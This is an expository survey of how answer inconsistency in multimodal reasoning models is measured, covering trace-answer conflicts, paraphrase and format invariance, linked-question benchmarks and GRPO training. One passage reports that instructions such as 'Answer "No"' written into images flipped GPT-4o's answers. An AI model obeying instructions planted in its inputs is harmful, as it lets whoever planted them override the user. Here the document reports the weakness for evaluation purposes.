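# Answer inconsistency in multimodal reasoning models: how it is measured and how training changes it

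## Background: multimodal reasoning models and how they are trained

Multimodal reasoning models are language models that take in images or video together with text and write out their reasoning before they answer. They often contradict themselves, and researchers use "inconsistency" to refer to two different kinds of contradiction.

Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, give an example from ConVBench, their benchmark of paired questions about the same image. A model answered "yes" when asked "Has the batter hit the ball?" and "towards" when asked whether the ball was flying towards the batter or away. A ball that the batter has just hit should be moving away, so at least one of the answers is wrong.

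The other example, from *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026), involves only one maths problem. The written reasoning in the response arrives at X = −11, but the answer submitted a line later is 10. The answer key also has 10, so an ordinary accuracy score counts the response as correct.

The batter case is an example of *cross-question inconsistency*, in which a model gives incompatible answers to questions that are reworded versions of each other or are logically linked. The maths case is an example of *trace-answer inconsistency*, in which the reasoning trace (the text a model writes before its final answer) supports a different answer or none at all. A model can easily have one problem without the other. For example, it could write one coherent trace that leads to "yes" and another that leads to "towards", and a check that compares each trace with its own answer would find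 no problem. If two answers about the same image are incompatible, at least one must be wrong, but a final answer can be correct even when its trace conflicts with it.

Recent papers mostly use "inconsistency rate" to describe how often a model's reasoning trace conflicts with its final answer. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of inconsistent responses by the number of responses from which both a trace and an answer could be extracted. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for the share of responses whose reasoning contradicts the final prediction, and Jia and colleagues also use it. Jing and colleagues, who study linked questions, report "consistency" instead. But the choice of term doesn't reliably indicate what is being compared, because *Video-R2* (Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues, 2025) also reports a consistency score, which compares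 trace with answer and counts only responses with correct answers. Interpreting a reported percentage therefore requires knowing which kind of inconsistency it refers to and what it is a percentage of.

### How images and video get into a language model

Most training experiments on answer inconsistency start from Alibaba's open Qwen-VL models, very often the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with three parts: a vision encoder, a small network called the merger, and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers, called a feature, for each patch. The merger combines each group of four neighbouring features into one visual token in the same space as the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes the visual tokens in sequence with the tokens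 of the question. Each visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 256 tokens.

Models process video as a series of still frames, usually not many. *Video-R1* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025), one of the first attempts to train video models to reason by reinforcement learning, used at most 16 frames per video in training, with up to 128 visual tokens per frame. Qwen2.5-VL also groups consecutive frames in pairs, which reduces a whole video to about a thousand tokens. For a ten-minute clip, 16 frames is about one every 38 seconds. Larger systems allow more frames and tokens. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives a default of one frame per second, two for tasks that need detailed timing, and a maximum of 81,920 tokens per video.

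The input must also indicate when each frame occurred. Qwen2.5-VL encodes this in the position numbers attached to the tokens. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, instead puts the time before the frames as ordinary text, such as "3.0 seconds" (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach, in which the model encodes each sampled frame as a separate image after a written timestamp.

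Sampling fewer frames from a video lowers accuracy. Feng and colleagues' finished model scored 57.4% on the benchmark Video-MME with 16 frames and 61.4% with 64. The choice of frames also matters. In *LDDR* (2026), a study of frame selection, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.0% on Video-MME's long videos with 32 evenly spaced frames and 54.0% when a selection method called MDP3 picked the frames. A missed event can explain a wrong answer, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model's answers to two linked questions disagree when it gets the same 16 frames with both.

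### The trace and the answer

A multimodal reasoning model typically writes its reasoning trace between "think" tags and its final answer between "answer" tags, a format specified in the prompt. Feng and colleagues also instruct the model to ponder like a human, suggest phrases such as "let me think" and "wait", and require only the option letter inside the answer tags for multiple-choice questions. Jia and colleagues keep the think tags but have the model put its final answer in a box.

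*VideoAuto-R1* (2026) uses a variant format in which the model answers, thinks, and then answers again. Any consistency check on such a response has to specify which of the two answers it compares with the trace.

Writing a trace often improves the answers. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL in "thinking" and ordinary versions, and *DataVista* (2026), a benchmark of videos that present data, compared them. Thinking raised overall accuracy from 46.2% to 55.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 57.3% to 62.9% for the 32-billion-parameter one. But it made the larger model slightly worse on questions that called for a judgement about the video's narrative.

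A model's answer can differ from its trace's conclusion because nothing in the architecture makes the two match. A language model generates one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. When the model reaches the answer tags, it conditions on the trace, but also on the image, the question and the answer options. If it has learned to predict the right letter directly from the image and options, it can do so regardless of what the trace contains.

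### Supervised fine-tuning

Models learn this format, and whatever reasoning goes into it, after their general pretraining. The usual recipe has two stages, of which the first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked examples. Each example consists of a question $q$, with its image or video, and a complete response $o$, trace and answer included. Training adjusts the model to raise

$$\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}),$$

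where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for the next token and $o_{<t}$ is the part of the response already written. In plain words, the model practises predicting each token of somebody else's solution.

The reasoning traces used as training examples usually come from a larger model. Feng and colleagues had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL write traces for their pool of 260,000 questions and kept 165,000 after filtering out poor or inconsistent ones. Kancheti and colleagues used the same model with a search procedure that explores many lines of reasoning, including some that backtrack from mistakes, and produced about 45,000 traces. Maaz and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the video and the correct answer and asked it for reasoning with timestamps. They then automatically discarded every trace that disagreed with its answer. This step matters for consistency because a model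 learns to imitate the relation between trace and answer in its training examples.

Practitioners call this stage a "cold start". *ViSS-R1* (2025) describes it as teaching the model what the special tags mean and how to think before answering. It does not reliably raise accuracy. With 16 frames, SFT alone raised the score of Feng and colleagues' model from 27.7% to 31.8% on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning in video, but lowered it from 72.2% to 69.2% on TempCompass, a test of general video understanding. Still, the stage seems useful as preparation for reinforcement learning. When they skipped it, the final model scored 31.8% on VSI-Bench, compared with 34.6% when they used both stages.

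Some researchers skip the SFT stage. Jia and colleagues start reinforcement learning directly from the released Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as do Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *GRPO-CARE*. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that models without prior SFT have mixed success at producing comprehensible, accurate traces, even when their answers score well. So when two papers report different rates of trace-answer inconsistency after reinforcement learning, part of the difference may come from the models' earlier training.

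### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Nearly all the work on inconsistency uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text-only mathematics. Older methods train a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate a response's expected score. GRPO estimates it from the scores of several responses to the same question.

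For each question, the procedure first samples a group of $G$ complete responses, called rollouts, from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Feng et al., Jia et al. and Jing et al. each use 8. A reward function then gives each rollout a score $r_i$. In the simplest case, a program awards 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Most set-ups also reward following the required format, and Kancheti et al.'s basic reward is half accuracy and half format.

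Next comes the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than its siblings. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward $\mu$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose three of eight rollouts are right, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8. If only one of the eight is right, its advantage is about +2.6, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a routine one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question in that round.

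Finally the model's weights change so that tokens from rollouts with positive advantage become more probable, and tokens from the others less so. To keep any single update from going too far, GRPO looks at the ratio $\rho$ between a token's probability under the updated model and its probability under the copy that produced the rollouts. The quantity to maximise, for each token, is

$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right),$$

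where clip holds the ratio within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of 1. Once a good token has become $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable as before, there is nothing more to gain from raising it in that round. Then the model samples new rollouts and the cycle repeats.

In this standard form, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. The response that derived −11 and submitted 10 gets a positive advantage for its whole text if some other rollouts in its group got the answer wrong, so training reinforces the derivation of −11 as much as the 10. Training that rewards only the final answer and the format is *outcome-only reinforcement learning*. Many papers call it "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", although the reward does not check the reasoning.

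GRPO usually carries one more term, the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, typically the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) *DeepSeekMath* estimates it token by token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

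which is zero where the two models give a token the same probability and positive everywhere else. Training subtracts this amount, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, from the objective. If the reference gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the trained model now gives it 0.8, the estimate is about 0.19, and a weight of 0.04 shrinks that to less than 0.01. The pull is weak on any one token, but it acts on all of them throughout training.

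The penalty is meant to stop the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Researchers disagree about whether it helps or hurts the link between trace and answer. Chen and colleagues argue that it hurts because traces are much longer than answers, so the penalty falls mainly on the reasoning and discourages the model from finding better ways to reason towards answers it already gets right. They remove it, and Jing and colleagues set its weight to zero. Feng and colleagues keep *DeepSeekMath*'s weight of 0.04, and Jia and colleagues use 0.01.

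Preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of responses to the same question, one marked better than the other, to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one.

### The recurring benchmarks

Studies in this area often use the same few tests. These tests were designed to score answers one question at a time, so researchers added the consistency measurements later.

- MathVista asks for mathematical reasoning about charts, diagrams, geometric figures and the like. It combines 28 older datasets with three new ones, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests.
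- MathVision, also written MATH-Vision, has 3,040 illustrated problems from 19 real mathematics competitions, as *MathGLM-Vision* (2024) describes it.
- MMMU asks exam-style questions with images across many academic disciplines.
- CVBench tests perception more than reasoning, with questions about which objects are present and where they are in relation to each other.
- PuzzleVQA presents computer-generated puzzles in which the model has to work out an abstract visual pattern.
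- MMVU asks expert-level questions about specialist videos from many disciplines. Feng and Chen and their colleagues use only its multiple-choice part.
- Video-MME asks general questions about short, medium and long videos, with or without subtitles.

These benchmarks differ a lot in difficulty for models of this size. After outcome-only GRPO, Cao and colleagues' Qwen2.5-VL-7B models answered 78% of CVBench correctly, 76% of PuzzleVQA and 68% of MathVista, but only 13% of MathVision. For video, Feng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, given 32 frames and no further training, scored 60.0% on the multiple-choice part of MMVU and 56.6% on Video-MME without subtitles.

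## Different answers when the same question is reworded or shown differently

A benchmark that asks each question only once can't show whether a small change to the wording or the image would have changed the answer. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and it answered yes. When they shifted the image two pixels to the left, a barely visible change, it answered no. It also answered no when they used the original image but asked "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?"

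The property that the model lacks here is invariance. If a change to the input leaves the right answer unchanged, it should leave the model's answer unchanged too. Write $f(I, q)$ for the model's answer to question $q$ about image $I$, and $(I', q')$ for the altered image or question. Invariance then requires

$$f(I', q') = f(I, q).$$

When the same question is reworded or shown differently, consistency only requires the two answers to match. This is the simplest case of cross-question consistency, since questions that differ in content need a rule for which answers are compatible. Because the matching answers don't have to be correct, a model can be perfectly consistent and still always be wrong.

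### Scoring a group of answers

Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, introduced VQA-Rephrasings, an early large test of how models handle reworded questions. They took 40,504 questions, one per image, from an existing dataset and had people write three rewordings of each, 121,512 in all. The writers saw the correct answer and had to write rewordings with the same answer. In a second round, annotators flagged 1,320 rewordings that were ungrammatical or had changed the question's intent, and writers redid those.

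To score a model, Shah and colleagues proposed the consensus score CS(k), the share of $k$-question subsets that the model answers wholly correctly. For a group $Q$ of $n$ wordings of one question,

$$CS(k) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{Q' \subset Q,\ |Q'| = k} S(Q'),$$

where $S(Q')$ is 1 if the model gets every question in the subset right and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are four wordings and the model gets three right. The four wordings form six pairs, and three of those pairs contain only right answers, so CS(2) is 3/6 = 0.5. For the same group CS(1) is 0.75, CS(3) is 0.25 and CS(4) is 0. Averaged over all groups, CS(4) is the share in which the model gets every wording right, a quantity also known as robust accuracy. "Right" is lenient here, since any answer that earns partial credit under the dataset's scoring rule counts.

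MUTAN, a model from that period, had a CS(1) of 56.7% and a CS(4) of 32.8%. If rewording a question had never changed whether MUTAN answered correctly, its CS(4) would also have been 56.7%. If its errors had fallen at random across wordings, its CS(4) would have been about 10%. Pythia, a stronger model whose ensemble version won a 2018 competition on this kind of question, had a CS(4) of only 39.5%.

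CS(k) combines being right with being consistent, and a model that gives the same wrong answer four times scores zero. Pairwise agreement ignores correctness and counts how many pairs of answers match:

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a_j].$$

Four identical wrong answers have an agreement of 1.

Exact matching works for yes/no questions and option letters, but not for free text. In *MM-R3*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) therefore used a language model to rate how similar two answers are in meaning. They reported $S_C$, the average similarity over all pairs of answers, and Con, the share of pairs whose similarity is above 0.7. If three answers have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, then $S_C$ is 0.7 and Con is 33%.

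### Rewording, restyling and masking

MM-R3 has three tasks. In the first, the model answers several wordings of the same question, written by GPT-3.5. In the second, a style-transfer program redraws a photograph of a place in different styles, such as mosaic or greyscale, and the model describes the place in two sentences from each version. In the third, the model identifies what kind of object is hidden behind lines, shapes or patches of colour.

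Chou and colleagues also asked each model the identical question four times to see how much its answers varied. BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 gave consistent answers 100% of the time, but their Con fell to about 48% on reworded questions. The 100% was expected because both models ran at temperature 0, which removes the randomness from generation. The drop shows that repeating a question can't detect sensitivity to wording. For models that ran with some randomness, the repeats give a useful baseline. GPT-4o's Con was 85% on repeated questions and 61% on reworded ones, so part of its inconsistency under rewording was ordinary variation between runs.

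Newer models did somewhat better on the same benchmark. *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2025) measured three open models of about 7 billion parameters before applying its method for making answers agree. The table gives Con, in percent.

| Model | Reworded question | Restyled image | Masked object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.6 | 19.0 | 65.6 |
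| LLaVA-NeXT | 49.2 | 55.3 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 65.8 | 61.7 | 34.6 |

Qwen2-VL is the most consistent of the three under rewording and restyling, but LLaVA-1.5 is by far the most consistent under masking, so a model doesn't have one general level of invariance. LLaVA-1.5's restyling score needs some caution because the 2024 paper reported 50.1% for a model of the same name on the same task. The two papers' rewording scores are close, so the set-up for image descriptions probably differed.

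Changes much smaller than restyling can also alter a model's answers. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested 27 alterations per image, mostly shifts of a few pixels, slight cropping or padding, and mild rotation. On NaturalBench, a set of simple questions about natural photographs, the average alteration changed 7% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, but 36% of the images had at least one alteration that changed the answer. Both figures come from the same responses, and the second will tend to grow as researchers try more alterations.

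For rewording, they had a language model write ten versions of each question and computed the entropy of the answers,

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of wordings that received answer $a$. Entropy is zero only when every answer is the same, which happened for 67% of questions. Accuracy on those stable questions was 85%, compared with 79% overall. Stability is therefore some evidence that an answer is right, but about one stable answer in seven was wrong.

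Answers change much more often when the damage to the image is more visible. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) reports that changing the exposure flipped 43% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers and 62% of Gemma-3-12B's on M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning. On robotics questions, the same kind of change flipped 19% and 26%, respectively.

### Paraphrase flips in medical models

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) measures how often models flip their yes/no answers about chest X-rays when a question is reworded. It pairs 26,850 questions with 92,856 rewordings. A judge model kept only the rewordings it considered to have the same answer as the original for every possible X-ray. Across nine models, flip rates ranged from 3.3% for a fine-tuned version of Google's MedGemma-4B to 36.8% for RadFM. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", flipped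 6–8% of answers, while changing "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?" flipped 25–35%.

The paper defines the flip rate as the share of questions for which at least one rewording changes the answer, but its main results give the share of individual rewordings that change the answer. The original MedGemma-4B changed its answer on 13.1% of rewordings on PadChest, a Spanish X-ray collection. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, counted a question as flipped if any of about five rewordings changed the answer, and the same model flipped on 74% of PadChest questions. The counting method can't explain the whole gap, because five rewordings that each flip 13.1% of the time could affect at most 65.5% of questions, even if no two flips fell on the same question. The two studies also used different sets of questions and different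 ways of reading the answer.

A flip rate also doesn't count changes that stop short of reversing the answer. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) measured the margin, the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". For one X-ray, MedGemma-4B's margin was 8.75 when asked "Is there pleural effusion?", or odds of about 6,000 to 1 in favour of yes. When asked "Is pleural fluid present?", its margin was −0.625, a slight preference for no. Over 158 questions, 14.6% of answers flipped, and the margin changed by 1.63 on average, which multiplies or divides the odds by about five.

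Answers flip more often when the model is uncertain, though confident answers like the one about pleural effusion can flip too. In the *Predictive Entropy* study, the model's uncertainty on the original wording predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both studies take the answer from the first word the model generates, so they don't show whether writing a reasoning trace first would make the answer more stable.

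A low flip rate can also come from ignoring the image. In *PSF-Med*, MedGemma-27B flipped on only 9.4% of one set of questions, but it gave the same answer 85% of the time when a blank grey image replaced the X-ray. The smaller MedGemma-4B flipped on 18.2% and kept its answer 66% of the time. Sadanandan and Behzadan see a trade-off between stability and use of the image, but the evidence is weak with so few models. The third model, CheXagent, doesn't fit this pattern, since it flipped most often but relied on the image less than MedGemma-4B. Some answers would also match by chance when only two are possible.

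### The same content as text or as a picture

Invariance should also hold when the same information arrives in a different form. van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave models each question as ordinary text, as an image of that text, and as a mixture of the two. Their main score is the share of questions for which all three answers are the same:

$$\text{RER} = \frac{\left|\{x : f(x_{\text{text}}) = f(x_{\text{image}}) = f(x_{\text{mixed}})\}\right|}{N}.$$

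A model might fail on an image of text because it can't read the text, so each model first transcribed the image, and only the questions it transcribed correctly were kept. Even on these questions, RER ranged from 6.6% for the smallest DeepSeek model to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 64.6%. All the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but this didn't eliminate the inconsistency.

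A model can be about equally accurate in each form and still give different answers to the same problem. On newly generated systems of equations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.0% from text, 48.7% from images and 46.0% from the mixture. But its three answers matched on only 24.7% of the problems, so the problems it solved often differed between forms.

Other studies use pictures of things other than text. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) covers chess positions, molecules, sheet music and graphs, which all have both a standard picture and a standard written notation. GPT-5 answered 80% of the questions correctly from notation and 63% from pictures. Its two answers to the same question agreed 62.7% of the time, compared with 34.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

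These questions have four options, so some agreement is luck. If a model's accuracy is $p_1$ in one form and $p_2$ in the other, and its errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the expected agreement is

$$p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{3}.$$

That comes to about 53% for GPT-5 and 26% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both models are roughly nine points above chance, even though GPT-5's raw agreement is almost twice as high. So most of GPT-5's advantage in agreement comes from being right more often.

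*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of reasoning models with others, although it measures accuracy, not whether a model gives the same answer to both versions of a question. It replaced words in exam questions with pictures of the things they name and tested 42 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.6. Every model did worse with pictures, by between 4.2 and 47.4 percentage points. The average drop was 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the others. This difference may not be due to reasoning, because the two groups differ in other ways and prompting non-reasoning models to think step by step didn't reliably reduce their drop.

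Some of the drop on this test may come from pictures that don't clearly convey the words they replace. Two annotators identified the intended concept 92% and 89% of the time when choosing from four options, and questions average between four and five pictures. Ambiguity can't explain most of the drop for the weaker models, since Gemini 3 Flash lost only 4.2 points on the same questions.

The gap also depends on the subject. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found drops of more than 60 points on maths tasks when text was rendered as images, but modest drops on tasks that mainly test knowledge. It also tests pages from real documents, because artificial rendering may exaggerate the problem. *R-C2*, by Zhang, Dong and colleagues, uses contradictions between the two forms as a training signal.

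### When the change isn't neutral

All these measures assume that the correct answer stays the same, but rewording a question can change it. "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?" concern the same finding but have opposite correct answers. For reasons like this, the judge model used to build *PSF-Med* rejected 93.3% of negation-based rewordings.

The *Predictive Entropy* study included such rewordings in its main count, then repeated the count without them. For a fine-tuned MedGemma, the number of questions with a flip fell only from 114 to 104, so bad paraphrases don't explain most of the inconsistency. The test included 750 rewordings that changed the clinical operation, as "rule out" does, yet the model flipped on at most 114 questions in total. It must have kept its answer on many of the 750 when it should have reversed it, and a flip rate counts that as consistency.

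Any set of paraphrases can contain subtler shifts in meaning. One MM-R3 question asks about the material of some vessels, and one of its rewordings begins "Can you identify the material". A model that answered "copper", "copper" and "yes" received a Con of 33%, although "yes" is a literal, if unhelpful, answer to the reworded question. People who checked 300 of the benchmark's rewordings judged 93% to be equivalent to the original. For restyled images the figure was 86%, so some apparent failures may be faults in the test.

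Changing an image can also change the right answer. Rotation can alter the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?", though not to a question about the squirrel's colour. Rosenfeld and colleagues also wrote instructions such as 'Answer "No"' across some images. For 92% of images, at least one such overlay changed GPT-4o's answer, compared with 19% for small sideways shifts. Following instructions written in an image is a different weakness from being sensitive to a shift of a few pixels.

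Open-ended answers can differ in wording and still be compatible. The similarity model used in MM-R3 scores "person" and "baseball player" at 54 out of 100, so Con would count the pair as inconsistent, although both could describe the same person. Average similarity avoids the sharp cut-off, but it gives partial credit to answers that contradict each other in similar words.

Finally, a change can remove the evidence needed to answer. When van Sprang and colleagues varied the font, colour and resolution of their text images, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer to every version of a question only 45.8% of the time. The figure rose to 65.7% when they counted only text the model had transcribed correctly. Much of the apparent inconsistency was therefore a failure to read small or blurry text.

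Masking can't be checked this way, because the task is meant to hide the object. Consistent answers are still possible, though. In a test by Chou and colleagues on 100 of the masked scenes, people named the object correctly 66% of the time, but 95% of their answers agreed across different masks. BLIP-2 was correct 28% of the time, and 82% of its answers agreed. Lower agreement isn't always a fault, since a few thin lines leave much more of an object visible than a solid rectangle does. A model that recognises a bench behind the lines and guesses "chair" behind the rectangle has given a reasonable answer both times.

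## Contradictory answers to logically linked questions

Two questions about the same image are logically linked if the answer to one limits what the answer to the other can be. "Is the door open?" and "Is the door closed?" have different correct answers, but a model that says yes to both has contradicted itself. Let $R$ be the set of answer pairs that can be true together. A model is consistent on the two questions if

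$$\big(f(I, q_1),\ f(I, q_2)\big) \in R.$$

For a reworded question, $R$ contains only matching answers. Linked questions follow other rules:

- Equivalence: each answer to one question settles the other. If the answer to "Is the door open?" is yes, the answer to "Is the door open or shut?" must be "open".
- Negation: the answers must be opposite, as with the open door and the closed door.
- Entailment: the link runs one way. A picture that contains a dog contains an animal, but a picture that contains an animal may have no dog in it. Of the four possible pairs of yes/no answers, only "yes" to the dog and "no" to the animal is a contradiction. Equivalence and negation each rule out two of the four.

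Asking logically linked questions is a stricter test than rewording one question. A model that answers yes to everything gives matching answers to every reworded yes/no question but fails on every negation pair. Repeating an answer also doesn't help when the two questions have different answer options, as in the batter example. Researchers usually ask the questions in separate prompts, so the model can't use its first answer to produce the second. It has to extract the same fact from the image twice and use it correctly both times.

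### Knowing a fact but not using it

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests this directly. Its benchmark, BedBench, shows a model two views of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks. In one task the model counts the blocks of each colour, and in another it names the most common colour or colours. The counts determine which colours are most common, so the researchers could compare a model's answer with its own counts.

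Across twelve open models, the answer matched the model's own counts for only 21.6% of objects, compared with 2.4% expected by chance. But these models were very bad at counting, so they may have had no stable count to base the answer on.

The researchers therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B on 800 counting examples, which raised the share of objects with every count correct from 3.0% to 68.6%. The trained model named the most common colours correctly 35.0% of the time from the images alone, and 74.2% of the time when it also received its own counts as text. For objects it had counted perfectly, these figures were 40.8% and 99.4%. So the model could count the blocks and compare the counts, but it often failed to combine the two skills when the question didn't ask for counts. The training covered only counting, so a model trained on both tasks might do better.

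### ConVBench's paired questions

ConVBench, which Jing and colleagues released in July 2026, applies the same idea to photographs. Its pairs fall into six categories: actions and states, complex counting (for example, with mirrors or partly hidden objects), spatial reasoning, causes and intentions, common sense, and time. Most of the images come from the photo collection MSCOCO.

GPT-4.1 wrote most of the pairs from the image, its captions and the positions of its objects. Each pair has a "direct" question, usually yes/no, and an "indirect" one, usually with two options. For the common-sense pairs, GPT-4.1 added a direct question to one from an older dataset. People then checked every pair. Jing and colleagues report that they accepted 389 pairs, corrected 150 and removed 147. These add up to 686, including the removed pairs, but the finished benchmark is also reported to have 686, so one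 of the figures must be wrong. The published percentages fit category sizes that add up to 686, which suggests that the models did answer that many pairs.

Jing and colleagues call the paired questions logically equivalent, but their definition is looser than the one above. It requires only that one answer follow from the other, in one direction, *with the help of the image*. They even instruct GPT-4.1 that the indirect answer should be hard to infer from the direct answer alone. In one pair, the first question is whether there are more people on the pavement than cars on the road, and the second is whether the number of people is greater or less than the number of cars. The correct answers are "no" and "less". But if the numbers were equal, "no" would still be correct and neither "greater" nor "less" would be.

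The benchmark has two scores. Robust accuracy is the share of pairs in which both answers are correct. Logical consistency is the share in which both are correct or both are wrong:

$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if both answers are right or both are wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if one is right and the other wrong.} \end{cases}$$

This formula compares whether the answers are correct, not what they mean. The difference doesn't matter if each question has two possible answers and the link is a true equivalence. For example, if the correct pair is "yes" and "away", the only way to get both wrong is "no" and "towards", and those answers are consistent with each other.

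It does matter when there are more possible answers. Suppose a photo shows five chairs, three of them occupied, and a model is asked how many are occupied and how many are empty. The answers 4 and 1 are both wrong, as are 4 and 4, but only the first pair is consistent, because it adds up to five chairs. The formula gives both pairs a score of 1.

Some of ConVBench's own pairs have the opposite problem, because coherent answers to them count as inconsistent. One pair asks whether a man is covering his face while smiling or laughing, then gives four options for why he is covering it. The correct answers are "yes" and "laughing uncontrollably". A model that chose "yes" and "finds this process embarrassing" would score 0, although people do laugh from embarrassment. This can happen even with only two options. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly answered that a clock did not show afternoon, but correctly answered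 that the time was closer to lunchtime than to midnight. These answers count as inconsistent, although both would be true at eleven in the morning.

### What the ConVBench scores contain

The two scores together show how often a model got both questions wrong and how often it got only one right. Write $A$ for robust accuracy and now let $C$ be the average consistency over all pairs. Then

$$\text{both wrong} = C - A, \qquad \text{one right, one wrong} = 1 - C.$$

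ConVLM-7B, which Jing and colleagues trained with a reward for agreement between paired answers, has a consistency of 73.36% and a robust accuracy (both answers correct) of 66.83%. It therefore got both questions wrong in about 6.5% of pairs and only one right in 26.6%. Its accuracy on single questions is about 80% (the robust accuracy plus half of that 26.6%), but it gets at least one question wrong in about a third of the pairs.

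The table gives the same breakdown, in percent, for a selection of models. Jing and colleagues averaged the scores over the six categories, and the last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Consistency | Both right | Both wrong | One right, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8 | 71.0 | 5.7 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0 | 70.8 | 4.2 | 25.0 |
| ConVLM-7B | 73.4 | 66.8 | 6.5 | 26.6 |
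| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.2 | 59.1 | 12.0 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 62.1 | 4.4 | 57.7 | 37.9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 56.1 | 34.5 | 21.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.3 | 32.8 | 20.6 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.9 | 33.2 | 8.7 | 58.1 |

The commercial models do much better than the open models without consistency training. GPT-4.1 ranks first, but its ranking may be less reliable because it also generated most of the questions.

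A higher consistency score isn't always an improvement. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores eleven points higher than the 3-billion-parameter version, but it gets both questions right slightly less often. The whole gain comes from pairs in which both answers are wrong.

DeepSeek-VL2-tiny is the extreme case. On complex counting, its consistency is 66% and its robust accuracy is zero, so it got both questions wrong 66% of the time. Random guessing between two options would do so only about a quarter of the time. The model may often have answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't match to any option, and two such answers would count as consistent.

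Qwen2.5-VL-3B's consistency of 41.9% is also odd, since guessing would give about 50%. If a model's errors on the two questions are independent, its consistency can fall below 50% only if it answers more than half of one kind of question correctly and less than half of the other. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answers about 62% of single questions correctly, so it may handle one question format much better than the other. In that case, some of the pairs in which it gets only one answer right reflect trouble with a format rather than conflicting readings of the image.

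### Linked questions without an answer key

Unlike computing ConVBench's consistency score, checking whether two answers fit together doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) turn a multiple-choice question into linked yes/no questions, one for each option. Since only one option is correct, a coherent model should say yes to the option it originally chose and no to the others.

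Their score uses the model's probabilities. Let $c_k$ be the probability that the model chooses option $k$ in the multiple-choice question, and $y_k$ the probability that it says yes to option $k$ on its own. The score is

$$\max_k \sqrt{c_k\, J_k}, \qquad J_k = \sqrt{y_k \cdot \min_{i \neq k}(1 - y_i)}.$$

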